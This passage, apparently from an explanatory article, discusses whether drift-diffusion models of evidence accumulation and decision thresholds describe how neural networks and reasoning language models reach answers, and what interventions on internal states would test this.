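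*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* tests whether internal measurements can distinguish networks that behave alike. Its 18 recurrent and 18 feedforward networks were trained on a version of the rats' click task until their accuracies were nearly equal. Persistence rose more at commitment in the recurrent networks (p = 0.013). The gap was clearer when the networks had to wait in silence before answering, and all three recurrent designs then scored above all three feedforward ones. When the sound continued until the end, only one recurrent design scored above the best feedforward design. Internal measurements can therefore provide information that behaviour can't, but three designs of each kind are a small sample. Neither family's result shows whether a threshold caused the commitment.

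### What a fit is good for

A drift-diffusion fit can be useful even when the language model decides by some other process. It can summarize thousands of runs in a few numbers and predict how much accuracy another thousand tokens of reasoning would add. Stine and colleagues likewise argue that the drift-diffusion model can describe how a person trades speed for accuracy whether or not that person accumulates evidence.

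Treating the fitted numbers as causes is riskier. When Stine and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to data from an extrema detector, it underestimated the signal-to-noise ratio and the non-decision time. Two language models that follow different rules could likewise appear to differ in drift rate. A developer might then give the "low-drift" model better information, even though its weakness is that it doesn't combine the information it already has.

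### What interventions should change

To show that a language model contains a decision variable and a threshold, researchers have to change each one and check for the effects that the drift-diffusion model predicts. For the first worked case (v = 0.5, s = 1, a = 1.5), these are:

| Intervention | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 1.9 |
| Push x by 0.5 toward the right answer at the start | 91% | 1.5 |
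| Push x by 0.5 toward the wrong answer at the start | 67% | 2.0 |
| Raise both thresholds from 1.5 to 2 | 88% | 3.0 |

A push on the decision variable should change both what the model chooses and how long it takes. If a push changes a reasoning model's answer but not when its reasoning ends, it probably affects how the model reports its answer rather than an accumulating balance of evidence. A push large enough to carry the decision variable past the threshold should end the reasoning almost at once.

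A push of 0.5 should also raise every later value of x by 0.5 until x reaches the threshold. In a leaky accumulator the effect would fade, and in a self-reinforcing one it would grow. The push should act like real evidence, so a hint that moves x by 0.5 in the opposite direction should cancel it. The test also needs random pushes of the same size as a control, since any large disturbance may change an answer.

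*Raising the threshold should not change how evidence accumulates.* The score gap should follow the same average course as before up to the point where the reasoning would normally have ended. The reasoning should then continue until the gap reaches a higher level, which should be the same on easy and hard questions. Accuracy should rise more on hard questions, where there is more room for improvement.

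To test for a stopping level, researchers would first have to find the part of the network that makes the token that closes the reasoning more likely as one answer's lead grows. Changing the lead at which that part responds should change the lead at which the reasoning ends, and disabling it should remove the link between the two. Just making the closing token less likely isn't enough, because that would lengthen the text however far ahead one answer was.

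Across layers, the threshold would have to be a point after which weak new evidence no longer changes the answer. If some component keeps the answer fixed from that point on, disabling it should let late evidence change the answer again.

Researchers have moved internal states from one answer to another, steered decisions and corrupted reasoning texts. Those experiments mainly tested whether the answer changed. None raised or lowered a stopping threshold while holding the evidence constant, so they reveal much more about what can influence a language model's answer than about whether a threshold determines it.
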